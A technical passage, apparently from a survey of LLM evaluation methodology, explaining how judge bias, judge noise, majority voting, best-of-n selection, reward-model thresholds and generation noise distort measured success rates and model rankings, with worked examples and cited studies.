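A judge's bias cancels in a comparison of two models only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both, though evaluators often assume that it cancels. Suppose two models each have a true success rate of 0.50. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 and 0.80 on the first model's answers, and 0.80 and 0.90 on the second's. The first model's apparent success rate is 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, and the second's is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45.

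For both models, the judge is right 85% of the time and has a Youden's J of 0.70. With 400 independent generations from each model, the standard error of the difference is 0.035, so a nonexistent gap between the models would look highly significant.

Fiedler found a real case of judges reversing the ranking of two models, in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. By the benchmark's answer key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. In the raw verdicts, it was 12.7 points behind with Mistral Large as the judge and 11.5 points behind with Gemma 4 31B, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. Mistral Large's Youden's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so its verdicts on Gemma 3 were nearly uninformative.

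Fiedler recommends checking whether Youden's J differs between the models, but notes that finding no difference doesn't make a comparison safe. The example above shows why, since J is the same for both models there. On the mathematics questions, which came close to that situation, the two models were 0.3 points apart and the differences in J were within sampling error, but the raw verdicts put Gemma 4.6 and 3.8 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. An evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately for each model.

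### What asking the judge again can change

Suppose the model replaces wheat flour with spelt, which contains gluten, and the judge overlooks this in three readings out of four. Then q, the probability that the judge passes this particular generation, is 0.75. A hundred verdicts on this recipe will average about 0.75, although the correct verdict is fail. Averaging repeated verdicts does not change the judge bias, because the mean of q over generations is P.

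Taking a majority vote, by contrast, moves each generation's chance of passing from q to something close to 0 or 1. With enough verdicts, every generation with q above one half passes and every one with q below one half fails. This changes the judge's sensitivity and specificity, sometimes for the worse.

Iyengar works through an example of a system that draws many answers and submits one that the judge passes. The system's maximum accuracy is the share of passed answers that are correct. The true success rate is 0.40. The judge always passes 90% of the correct answers and never passes the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% have q = 0.75 and 40% have q = 0.05.

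| | One verdict | Majority of many verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-pass rate | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Correct share of passed answers | 0.561 | 0.500 |
| Judged success rate | 0.642 | 0.720 |

Voting cannot help the correct answers because the judge gives each one the same verdict every time. For 60% of the wrong answers, the judge often gives a pass by mistake, and voting makes it do so every time. In general, voting lowers the share of passed answers that are correct when it multiplies the number of wrong answers that pass by a larger factor than the number of correct answers that pass.

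Iyengar also gives a case where voting helps select correct answers. If every correct answer has q = 0.6 and the wrong answers are as before, voting raises the sensitivity from 0.60 to 1 and the share of passed answers that are correct from 0.460 to 0.526. But voting makes the estimate of the success rate worse here too. The judged rate rises from 0.522 to 0.760, further from the true 0.40, because voting removes the wrongful fails that had offset some of the wrongful passes.

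*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reaches more optimistic results by making a stronger assumption, that the judge has one fixed false-pass rate for a task. It proposes strengthening the judge by majority vote, with each query in a fresh context to keep evaluations independent. If every wrong answer in Iyengar's example had q = 0.47, enough votes would reject them all. But the average false-pass rate is 0.47 in both this version and the original example, so an evaluator cannot tell from the average alone whether voting will help. A fresh context prevents one verdict from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the same misleading text each time.

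The chance of accepting a wrong answer also depends on how the verdicts are combined. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, considers a fixed wrong answer that passes each check with probability 1/4. With three independent checks, the probability of accepting it is 5/32 (16%) if a majority must pass it, and 37/64 (58%) if one pass is enough.

Iyengar tested the condition on real verdicts by drawing each call at random from the eight judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one call with a majority vote of nine calls raised the pass rate from 0.507 to 0.534 for wrong answers and from 0.931 to 0.955 for correct ones. The share of passed answers that were correct, averaged over problems, hardly changed. On GPQA, voting reduced the number of wrong answers passed by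 a quarter and raised the correct share from 0.569 to 0.638.

Panels of different judges have a similar limit. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates a judge's lasting preferences from its noise on each occasion. If the preferences of k judges vary with variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, their average has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

which never falls below ρσ², however large the panel. Twelve judges with ρ = 0.9 reduce this part of the error about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while their random noise falls to 29% of one judge's. Any bias common to all judges passes through undiminished. Asking a single judge again corresponds to ρ = 1.

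### How false passes accumulate

The at-least-one rate is far more sensitive to wrongful passes than the average rate is. On an item that the model never solves, every recorded success is false. If each wrong answer has a 2% chance of passing, the probability of at least one recorded success in k attempts is 1 − 0.98^k, which is 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100. To keep this probability below 5% for 100 attempts, the judge would have to reject at least 99.95% of wrong answers.

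The unbiased pass@k formula does not correct for wrongful passes, because it estimates the chance that the judge passes at least one of k attempts, whether or not any of them is correct. Wrongful fails do much less harm. If the model solves an item 5% of the time and the judge fails 30% of correct attempts but never passes an incorrect one, the chance that the judge passes at least one of 100 attempts is 97%, while the true chance of at least one success is 99%.

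The same calculation applies to safety tests that look for rare harmful answers. With 25 continuations per prompt, as in *RealToxicityPrompts*, a classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless continuations would flag at least one continuation for 40% of prompts, even if the model never produced a toxic one.

These figures assume a 2% false-pass rate on every item. If the judge instead passed every wrong answer on 2% of the items and none on the rest, the average false-pass rate would be the same, but only 2% of unsolvable items would ever be scored as solved. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, against each problem's public tests and its full tests. The false-pass rate was zero for most problems and large for a few. An evaluator therefore needs to know how false passes are spread across items before extrapolating to many attempts.

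Judging each answer several times helps only with false passes that vary between readings. If a judge has a 2% chance of passing each wrong answer, the chance that at least one of 100 wrong answers passes is 87%. Requiring two passes out of three readings cuts this to 11% if the errors are independent across readings, but leaves it at 87% if the 2% of wrong answers that pass do so on every reading.

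### Resampling until an answer passes

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by generating programs until one passed a check. For two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, they used the original unit tests as the judge and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the ground truth. They drew at least 200 samples per task and model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

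That share is the best accuracy resampling can reach, even with unlimited attempts. It was lower for weaker models, and for many of them it was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison.

More attempts also made the next accepted program less trustworthy. Easy tasks pass early, so the tasks still open after several rejections are mostly hard ones, on which wrong programs are more common. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model of this process to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It solves 58% of tasks with probability 0.87 and the other 42% with probability 0.13. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following results:

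| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a passing program | Tasks with a correct accepted program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 56% |
| 2 | 82% | 64% |
| 3 | 88% | 67% |
| 10 | 99% | 71% |
| No limit | 100% | 72% |

A single rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%. From the third attempt on, a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the evaluator should stop after two attempts. In the experiments on real samples, with the harm set at four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models.

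This study used deterministic tests written by humans. An LLM judge also rejects some correct answers. This delays acceptance but does not remove the ceiling, because the ceiling depends on the share of passing answers that are correct.

Iyengar later made the argument more exact by showing that, for one item, the probability of submitting a correct answer after N attempts is the share of passed answers that are correct times the probability that at least one answer passes. The latter is 1 − (1 − P)^N, where P is the probability that a single answer passes. Compared with a judge of the same sensitivity and no false passes, the loss is at most N times the false-pass rate. At a 2% false-pass rate, five attempts lose at most 10 percentage points, so with few attempts the results are close to those of a judge with no false passes. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds a second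 limit on selection, the generator's *coverage*, which is roughly how well its samples reach the good answers.

Iyengar also reports that stronger models have higher false-positive rates. On HumanEval, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This seems to contradict the 2024 finding, but the two studies use "false positive" for different fractions. Iyengar measures the share of wrong answers that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues' ceiling depends on the share of passing answers that are wrong.

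Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the judge passes 2% of its wrong answers, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and the judge passes 30% of its wrong answers. If the judge passes all correct answers, 15% of the weak model's passes are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. But the judge bias is larger for the strong model, at 0.03 compared with 0.018 for the weak model.

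### Moving a reward model's threshold

An example shows how much the judged rate can change with the threshold. Suppose a reward model's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 2 for successful answers and 0 for failed answers, and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The true success rate is again 0.30.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Judged success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
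| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The same answers and scores can give any rate from 0.17 to 0.50, depending on the threshold. A threshold of about 1.28 gives the true rate of 0.30, and an evaluator with labelled data could find it. But that threshold is correct only when the true rate is about 0.30. With the same threshold, a model with a true rate of 0.60 would get an estimate of 0.50, and one with a true rate of 0.10 would get 0.17.

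Using a fixed threshold also means assuming that different models' answers have the same score distributions. If the reward model gives every answer from a second model an extra 0.5, right or wrong, because the answers are more polished, a true success rate of 0.30 becomes a judged rate of 0.42. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on MATH-500 and found signs of such a shift. At a fixed threshold, wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B passed more often than those from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B for 16 of the 19 reward models. When the threshold was set separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true for only 9. Setting separate thresholds this way requires labelled answers from every model being compared.

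### Selecting and scoring with the same reward model

Many systems generate n answers and keep the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-n. If the evaluator grades the kept answer with the same reward model and threshold, that answer passes whenever any of the n answers would have passed. The reported success rate is therefore the probability that the judge would pass at least one of the n answers, 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is the probability that it passes a single answer. This holds regardless of the kept answer's actual quality.

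The inflation can be large even with a decent judge. Suppose judge A scores ten answers per item, the true success rate is 0.30, and one passing answer per item is kept at random. The recorded success rate is 99%, but only 66% of the kept answers are correct. Selection improves accuracy from 30% to 66%, and the recorded rate overstates that improvement.

Scores on a continuous scale behave similarly. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. The *reliability* λ is the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that an answer whose score is x above average has a true quality only λx above average, if the errors average zero. Arbuzov gives the resulting overstatement for the best of n answers as √(V(1 − λ)) × m, where V is the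 variance of the error and m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. With equal variances of 1 for quality and error, λ is 0.5:

| Answers per item (n) | Gain in score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

Half the apparent gain is error at every n, but true quality keeps rising as n grows. Gao and colleagues found that with real reward models, true quality eventually falls. Because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, they used scores from a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences and selected answers by the proxy's score. As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then declined.

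Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with the curve d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the proxy. The variable d is the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n, which measures how far selection moves the distribution of answers from the original one. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Because d grows slowly, from 2.4 at n = 1,000 to 3.2 at n = 60,000, the score may not start to decline at moderate n. The team chose the curve using data up to n = 1,000, then checked its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores.

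The simple noise model cannot produce a decline, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have some other structure. One possibility is a rare kind of bad answer that earns a very high score, which testing a reward model on ordinary answers would seldom reveal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance that best-of-n finds such an answer depends on how often the original model produces one and on the number of draws. If such answers make up one in a thousand and always get the top score, best-of-10 selects one 1% of the time and best-of-1,000 selects one 63% of the time.

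Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The highest attainable gold score grew roughly as √(log M), which rises by only 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. In their theory, the amount of preference data limits the true gain, no matter how many answers there are to choose from. Both experiments use another reward model as the measure of truth, so they can't reveal errors that the proxy and gold models share.

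Using the same noisy score to choose among versions of a model causes the same overstatement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by some amount e, measured with noise whose standard deviation is also e. If the developer keeps the change only when it measures as an improvement, the measurements of kept changes are too high by 1.53e on average, so a change that makes the system worse by e appears to improve it by about half of e.

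Scoring the selected answer again removes at most part of the inflation. If a reward model always gives the same text the same score, rescoring removes none of it. A new verdict from the same LLM judge removes the random error in the earlier verdict but keeps the judge's consistent biases. A different judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the selector's. To measure how often selected answers succeed, the evaluator needs labels whose errors are unrelated to the scores used for selection.

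## Experiments that sample many answers per item

Some items have an answer key or an automatic test, so a program can check each answer. The program always gives the same text the same verdict, which removes judge noise, and if the key is right, there is no judge bias either. When researchers sample hundreds or thousands of answers to such an item, any variation in the verdicts comes from the evaluated model.

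Researchers can also use large samples to test how accurate small ones are. With 1,000 answers, the standard error of an item's success rate is at most 0.016, and with 10,000 it is at most 0.005. Researchers can therefore treat the full sample's rate as the true rate, draw a few of the stored answers at random, and measure how far the rate in the smaller sample is from it.

### Generation noise in comparisons of models

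Wang used about 1,000 answers per problem from each model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. For each pair of models with similar accuracy, Wang calculated the difference between their scores on every problem. Wang then separated generation noise, which arises because a model's answers to the same problem vary, from noise due to the choice of problems, which arises because another 500 problems might have suited one of the models better.

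With one answer per problem, generation noise contributed about twice as much standard error to the difference as the choice of problems did, because most of the variation in difficulty cancels out. At that ratio, averaging five answers per problem cuts the standard error of the difference by about 40%, and averaging more can cut it by at most about 55%.

The ratio was about six for two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging each run's results over five successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. The checkpoints differ slightly from one another, so averaging over them only approximates sampling one model five times, but the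 increase is close to what the variance formula predicts.

Wang also estimated the smallest difference that an evaluator could detect between two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate standard errors, one answer per problem | 6% | 12% |
| Separate standard errors, many answers averaged | 4% | 8% |
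| Difference taken on each problem, one answer | 4% | 8% |
| Difference taken on each problem, many answers averaged | 1–2% | 2–4% |

A detectable difference may still be unimportant. Wang gives the example of two models, one that is right 60% of the time on every question and one that is right 90% of the time. If users can take a majority vote over many answers, both models reach 100% accuracy.

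The small-sample correction is needed to measure the two kinds of noise with few answers per item. In Wang's test with 5 of the stored MATH500 answers per problem, the uncorrected estimate of the paired between-item variance was off by 70%, and the correction reduced the error to an acceptable level. If two models have identical success rates on every problem, for example, the true variance is zero, but five answers per problem from each model will almost always show some differences, which the uncorrected estimate counts as variance.

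Temperature changes the balance between generation noise and noise from the choice of questions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, generation noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature therefore replaced noise that more answers per question can reduce with noise that they can't, as expected from Miller's worked example. When models wrote out their reasoning first, generation noise remained larger even at the low temperature.

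### How success rates vary across items

Wang grouped models by overall accuracy and plotted each group's success rate on every question. The rates were more bimodal for better models, with clusters near 0 and 1, while the rates for very weak models usually had a single peak. Because each group's rate averages over several models, a single model's rates may be more extreme than these curves suggest.

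A Beta distribution of item success rates with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the average accuracy, predicts the noise well. For p = 0.5, about a fifth of the items have success rates below 0.1 and another fifth above 0.9. The within-item variance under this distribution is p(1 − p)/2. If two models have the same success rate on each item, their scores differ only through generation noise, and the variance of the difference is twice the within-item variance, or p(1 − p). One model's score with a single answer per item has the same variance. This explains Wang's finding that, for most pairs of models with one answer per item, the standard error of the paired difference is about as large as that of either model's own score. This rule of thumb fails on multiple-choice tests when models do little better than chance, because every item then has nearly the same success rate.

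In 2024, Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per problem, mostly from Llama 3 models that are far weaker than current ones. On 128 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, the smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, succeeded at least 75% of the time on 84 problems, between 25% and 75% on 29, and less than 25% on 15. Harder benchmarks had many more problems with very low success rates. On 128 problems from MATH, the same model solved 82.9% at least once in 100 attempts and 98.4% at least once in 10,000. An evaluator who drew 100 answers per problem would typically have recorded no correct answers for about 20 problems that the model could occasionally solve.

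Gemma-2B, a smaller model, solved programming problems from CodeContests in 0.02% of single attempts. With 10,000 attempts per problem, it solved 10 of the 140 problems (7.1%) at least once. Someone who saw only the 0.02% average would probably conclude that the model can't do the task at all.

Some of the rare successes on mathematics problems may be lucky guesses, since the check compares only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct GSM8K answers and judged it valid in over 90% of cases. They did not check the reasoning of Pythia-160M, a very small model. Its single attempts at MATH problems were correct only 0.27% of the time, but it reached the right answer to 57% of the problems at least once in 10,000 attempts. Guessing probably accounts for much of that increase.

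### Errors in exact checks

While reading those answers, Brown and colleagues found a GSM8K problem whose answer key was wrong. It was the only problem on which the larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, was never marked correct in 10,000 attempts. Zero successes in 10,000 puts the judged success rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence, no matter how often the model's answer was right.

Software tests had more errors. In SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, the tests for 34 bugs (11.3%) gave different results when Brown and colleagues reran them on the same program. For 30 of those 34, even the benchmark's own reference solution sometimes failed. Two of the bugs involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a program that didn't sort its output passed on some runs and failed on others. These inconsistent results are judge noise, which the tests were not supposed to have. The team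 ran the unreliable tests 11 times and took the majority result. They also repeated the analysis without those bugs and found a similar trend.

The CodeContests tests reject some correct programs, and rerunning the tests does not fix this. Of 122 problems that came with correct Python solutions, 35 had at least one such solution that failed the tests. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but their tests accept only one. Others have test inputs that break the problem's rules, because a program generated them by altering valid inputs. On these problems, a model's judged success rate can be lower than its true rate no matter how many programs it writes.

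### How many trials a ranking needs

Hariri and colleagues tested how many trials it takes for a ranking of models to settle, where one trial is one answer to every question. They had each of 11 models answer every problem from four mathematics contests 80 times. They then resampled the trials and recorded how many it took for the ranking by average score to match the ranking from all 80 and keep matching it as more trials were added.

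The ranking by average score took an average of 27 trials to settle for BrUMO 2025 and 44 for HMMT 2025, while rankings by the best version of pass@k took 49 and 70. For AIME 2025, the ranking by average score did not settle within 80 trials, and with 20 models it did not settle for any of the contests.

Requiring the complete ranking to settle is strict, because two nearly equal models can keep swapping places. In all four contests, the ranking after ten trials had a Kendall correlation above 0.90 with the 80-trial ranking, which means that about 95% of model pairs were in the same order. The 80-trial ranking is itself only an estimate of the true one. When Hariri and colleagues gave the same rank to neighbouring models that they could not tell apart with 95% confidence, the 20 models had only 11 distinct ranks on AIME 2025.

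Their simulation with weighted coins avoids this problem because the true rates are known. Two of the simulated models had average success rates of 0.608 and 0.6213 over 30 questions. With 80 trials per question, the better one ranked higher 84% of the time. Reaching 95% took 199 trials per question, or almost 6,000 answers from each model.

Results from an earlier version of a model can reduce the number of trials needed for the new version. In another simulation, Hariri and colleagues used trials of the old versions as the prior for ranking the new ones. A few old trials improved the ranking when new trials were scarce. Too many outweighed the new trials and made the ranking worse than it would have been with a uniform prior.

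### Predicting many attempts from few

Kazdan and colleagues tested predictions of pass@k on the data from Brown and colleagues and on similar data from attempts to make models answer harmful requests. Each dataset has 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. In the main comparison, each method predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 from 10,000 attempts in total, or 50 to 100 per problem. The true values came from the full data.

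Fitting a straight line to the logarithms did worst and often predicted pass rates above 100%. An earlier method, which sorts the observed success rates into bins and fits a Beta distribution to the bins, consistently predicted too few successes at large k. Its bins are widest where success rates are lowest, so the fitted distribution puts too many problems at low rates. Kazdan and colleagues' method fits the Beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and came closest to the true values. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the others'.

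Kazdan and colleagues' method also samples adaptively, giving the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties in favor of the problem with the fewest attempts. For a simpler estimator of pass@k, they derive the ideal allocation, which gives each problem a share of the attempts proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)), where p is the model's success rate on that problem. This share is largest when p is 1/(2k), so predicting pass@1,000 depends most on problems that the model solves about once in 2,000 attempts.

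The direct fit seems to reduce error more than adaptive sampling does. Kazdan and colleagues say they could not easily isolate the effect of adaptive sampling on the real data, so they tested it on simulated problems with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. With even sampling and 256 attempts at 64 problems, the mean squared error for pass@1,000 was 0.030 for the binned fit and 0.000017 for the direct fit. Adaptive sampling reduced the direct fit's error to 0.000006. This test favours the direct fit because an even spread is a Beta distribution. Real success rates may not follow a Beta distribution, and if they don't, the prediction can stay wrong however many attempts the evaluator makes.

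Adaptive sampling helps most when a few problems are much harder than the rest. If nearly all are hard, it distributes samples almost evenly. The tests also can't check predictions about behaviours rarer than about one in 10,000, which matter to a company whose models answer billions of requests.

### Choosing the next prompt

An evaluator may want to know how many prompts have a success rate above some threshold. Kher and colleagues used four benchmarks to test how well their method for choosing the next prompt to sample estimates this number. They stored 20 answers per prompt for two agent benchmarks, GAIA (web research) and ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), and at least 100 for the other two. They then drew from the stored answers to simulate each sampling strategy 1,000 times.

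Far fewer items had high success rates than a single run would suggest. On GAIA, an agent answered 17 of 27 questions correctly in one run at temperature zero, but the most likely number of questions with a success rate above 90% was 6. Some difference is expected, since one correct answer doesn't show that a model is reliable. A single run can also misidentify the hard items. On ALFWorld, the agent failed 4 of 15 tasks in a single run, but it completed two of those four in at least 10 of 15 repeated attempts.

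An average can hide differences between questions. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, a judge preferred the first of two models about half the time overall. But it preferred the first model more than 75% of the time on 23 questions, and the second model on about 20 others, so the two models had different strengths.

Kher and colleagues measured how many fewer answers adaptive sampling needed to match the accuracy of an even split of the full budget. The reduction depended on the benchmark and the threshold.

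| Benchmark | Thresholds | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 0.5 to 0.95 | 40–67% |
| ALFWorld | 0.5 to 0.95 | 20–53% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 0.5 to 0.8 | 54–84% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 0.95 | 0% |

On JailbreakBench, the model refused most requests nearly every time. A few answers are enough to show that such a request has a refusal rate above 0.8, so the remaining answers can go to requests whose rates are still uncertain. Showing that the rate is above 0.95 takes many answers for every request, so the adaptive method saves few answers. At two of the MT-Bench thresholds, the adaptive method never reached and held the accuracy of the even split.

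The savings from adaptive sampling are smaller by a stricter measure. Kher and colleagues measured error against the posterior from all the stored answers, which depends partly on the prior. With an average of ten answers per prompt on GAIA, splitting the answers evenly across prompts gave 3.4 times the error of adaptive sampling. The ratio fell to 1.1 when error was measured against a simple count of the prompts whose observed rate was above the threshold. They point out that this count is itself noisy with 20 answers per prompt. Adaptive sampling quickly reaches the result that all 20 answers would have given, but that result may still be some way from the true value.

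Adaptive sampling complicates comparisons because it may draw different numbers of answers from two systems on the same prompt. Kher and colleagues address this by choosing each prompt for both systems together. In a simulation with one answer for every two prompts on average, this method identified the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for an even split.

### When more items help more

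More answers per item reduce generation noise, but the noise from the choice of items remains. The two are equal when the number of answers per item is the within-item variance divided by the between-item variance. Beyond that point, the number of items is the tighter limit. Wang's results imply very different values for it:

| Quantity | Answers per item at which the two are equal |
|---|---|
| One model's score, if success rates follow Wang's Beta distribution | 1 |
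| Difference between two finished models on MATH500 | about 4 |
| Difference between two training runs on SWE-bench Verified | about 36 |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways to use a fixed number of model calls. Differences between items made up about 80% of the variance. Repeating every call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using new items first and then new wordings of the prompt. Calling the model once per item reduced the error only until the items ran out. Wang found that generation noise was the larger source of variance, but in differences between models, where most of the variation in item difficulty cancels.

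In Hariri and colleagues' simulation, the 199 trials rank the models with average success rates of 0.608 and 0.6213 on those 30 questions only. An evaluator might want to know which model is better at such questions in general. If the between-item variance of the difference were 0.032, as in the earlier example of two models, the standard error with 30 questions would be at least 0.033, however many answers each model gave. Detecting the difference of 0.0133 would take about 700 questions, even with unlimited answers to each.

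Related items provide less information than the same number of unrelated items. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that SWE-bench draws all its tasks from 12 software projects. If each project supplies m tasks, and results on two tasks from the same project have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for unrelated tasks. With 500 tasks divided equally among 12 projects, a correlation of only 0.05 triples the variance, so the 500 tasks are as informative as about 165 unrelated ones. Sampling more answers per task can't fix this, and adding tasks from the same projects helps only a little. The study found that public results from a few earlier systems were enough to plan how many tasks and projects a typical new evaluation needs.

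Sampling more answers per item is still the right choice when the evaluator cares only about a fixed list of items, or about what a model can achieve in many attempts at each item.

### What exact checks leave out

All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and Wang leaves open whether the findings extend to other evaluations. Judged tasks add judge noise, which could change the best balance between sampling new answers and adding new items. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which used a fixed panel of three judges, the variance from drawing new responses was 0.25 to 0.45 for the three models tested, and the variance from judging was at most 0.18. These estimates rest on only three responses per model, and a variance estimated from three values can easily be wrong by a factor of several. The results may also differ with a single judge or a different rubric. When judge noise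 is large, an evaluator can also allocate verdicts adaptively, as in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*.

These experiments also can't measure how far a judge's verdicts depart from the truth. Brown and colleagues found that a reward model can miss many correct answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts on MATH, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When a reward model or a majority vote picked the final answer, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. These methods seldom picked the correct answer when it was rare among the samples.

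A larger sample also cannot settle what counts as success. Hariri and colleagues rescored their models' answers with rubrics that weighted correctness, format, confidence and a verifier model's scores differently. The same model came first under every rubric they selected, but several in the middle changed places. Kher and colleagues measured MT-Bench preferences with one judge, GPT-4.1 mini at temperature zero, and another judge might have preferred different answers.

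*CyclicJudge* makes the same point in its variance formula. More items and more generations shrink the noise terms, but the term for differences in leniency between judges depends only on the number of judges. That term reaches zero when every judge in the available pool has scored the answers, though any leniency shared by the whole pool remains.

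## Experiments that repeat the same judge on the same answer

To measure judge noise, an experimenter sends the same judge the same answer and grading prompt many times. Any change in the verdict then comes from the judge, not from the evaluated model.

In most of these experiments, the judge chooses the better of two answers, so the results are only a rough guide to how often a pass-or-fail verdict would change.

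### Fifty trials on each question

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges on 29 questions from ten categories. Each question came with two fixed answers. Each judge chose between them 50 times at a temperature of 1, with a tie allowed, and also scored each answer separately 50 times. Yagubyan measured inconsistency as the minority share, the share of trials that differed from the judge's most common choice on that question.

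| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minority share | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median minority share | 4% | 6% |
| Highest on any question | 46% | 56% |
| Questions with the same choice every time | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Questions above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |

The medians were well below the overall mean of 13.6%, or about one changed choice in seven, so the judges were much steadier than the mean suggests on a typical question. A few questions account for most of the noise. GPT-4o-mini had a mean minority share of 39% on coding questions, while both judges stayed below 5% on knowledge and role-play. The highest value exceeds 50% because the judge had three possible choices and made its most common choice in only 44% of the trials.

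Two features of the design probably raise these figures. Yagubyan deliberately picked answers of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and a pair with a clear winner would have produced fewer reversals. The order of the two answers also varied at random between trials. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first would change its choice when the order changed, even if it had no noise.

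When scored separately, the two answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither scored significantly higher across all questions. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can produce a winner even when the judge's preference is weak or nonexistent. The evidence for a nonexistent preference is thin, because the test pools all the questions and gaps in opposite directions cancel. Repeated scores of one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12. A gap of 0.36 on one question would be small but probably real, because it is three standard errors.

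Noise in scores also matters when an evaluator converts them to pass or fail. If repeated scores of an answer are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6, an answer whose average is 0.3 points above the threshold passes 69% of the time, and one 1.2 points above passes 98%.

### How many trials it takes to settle a choice

Yagubyan also drew smaller sets of trials at random and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched it 86.6% of the time. The body of the paper gives these numbers of trials for higher rates of agreement:

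| Questions | 90% agreement | 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with an average minority share below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with an average minority share of 10% or more | 15 | more than 50 |

According to the abstract, 95% agreement takes 11 trials on average, "rising to 15 for high-variance questions", but in this table 15 trials reach only 90% agreement on those questions.

If every question had a minority share of 13.6%, the majority of three trials would match the judge's usual choice about 95% of the time. Reaching that rate actually takes 11 trials because the noise is concentrated in questions where the judge is almost evenly split. On those questions, even the majority over 50 trials is partly due to chance.

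The paper describes the expected reversals as "incorrect outcomes", but it has no independent record of which answer was better. It treats the judge's own majority choice as correct, so the experiment measures consistency rather than accuracy. A judge that made the same wrong choice 50 times would score perfectly.

### Temperature zero

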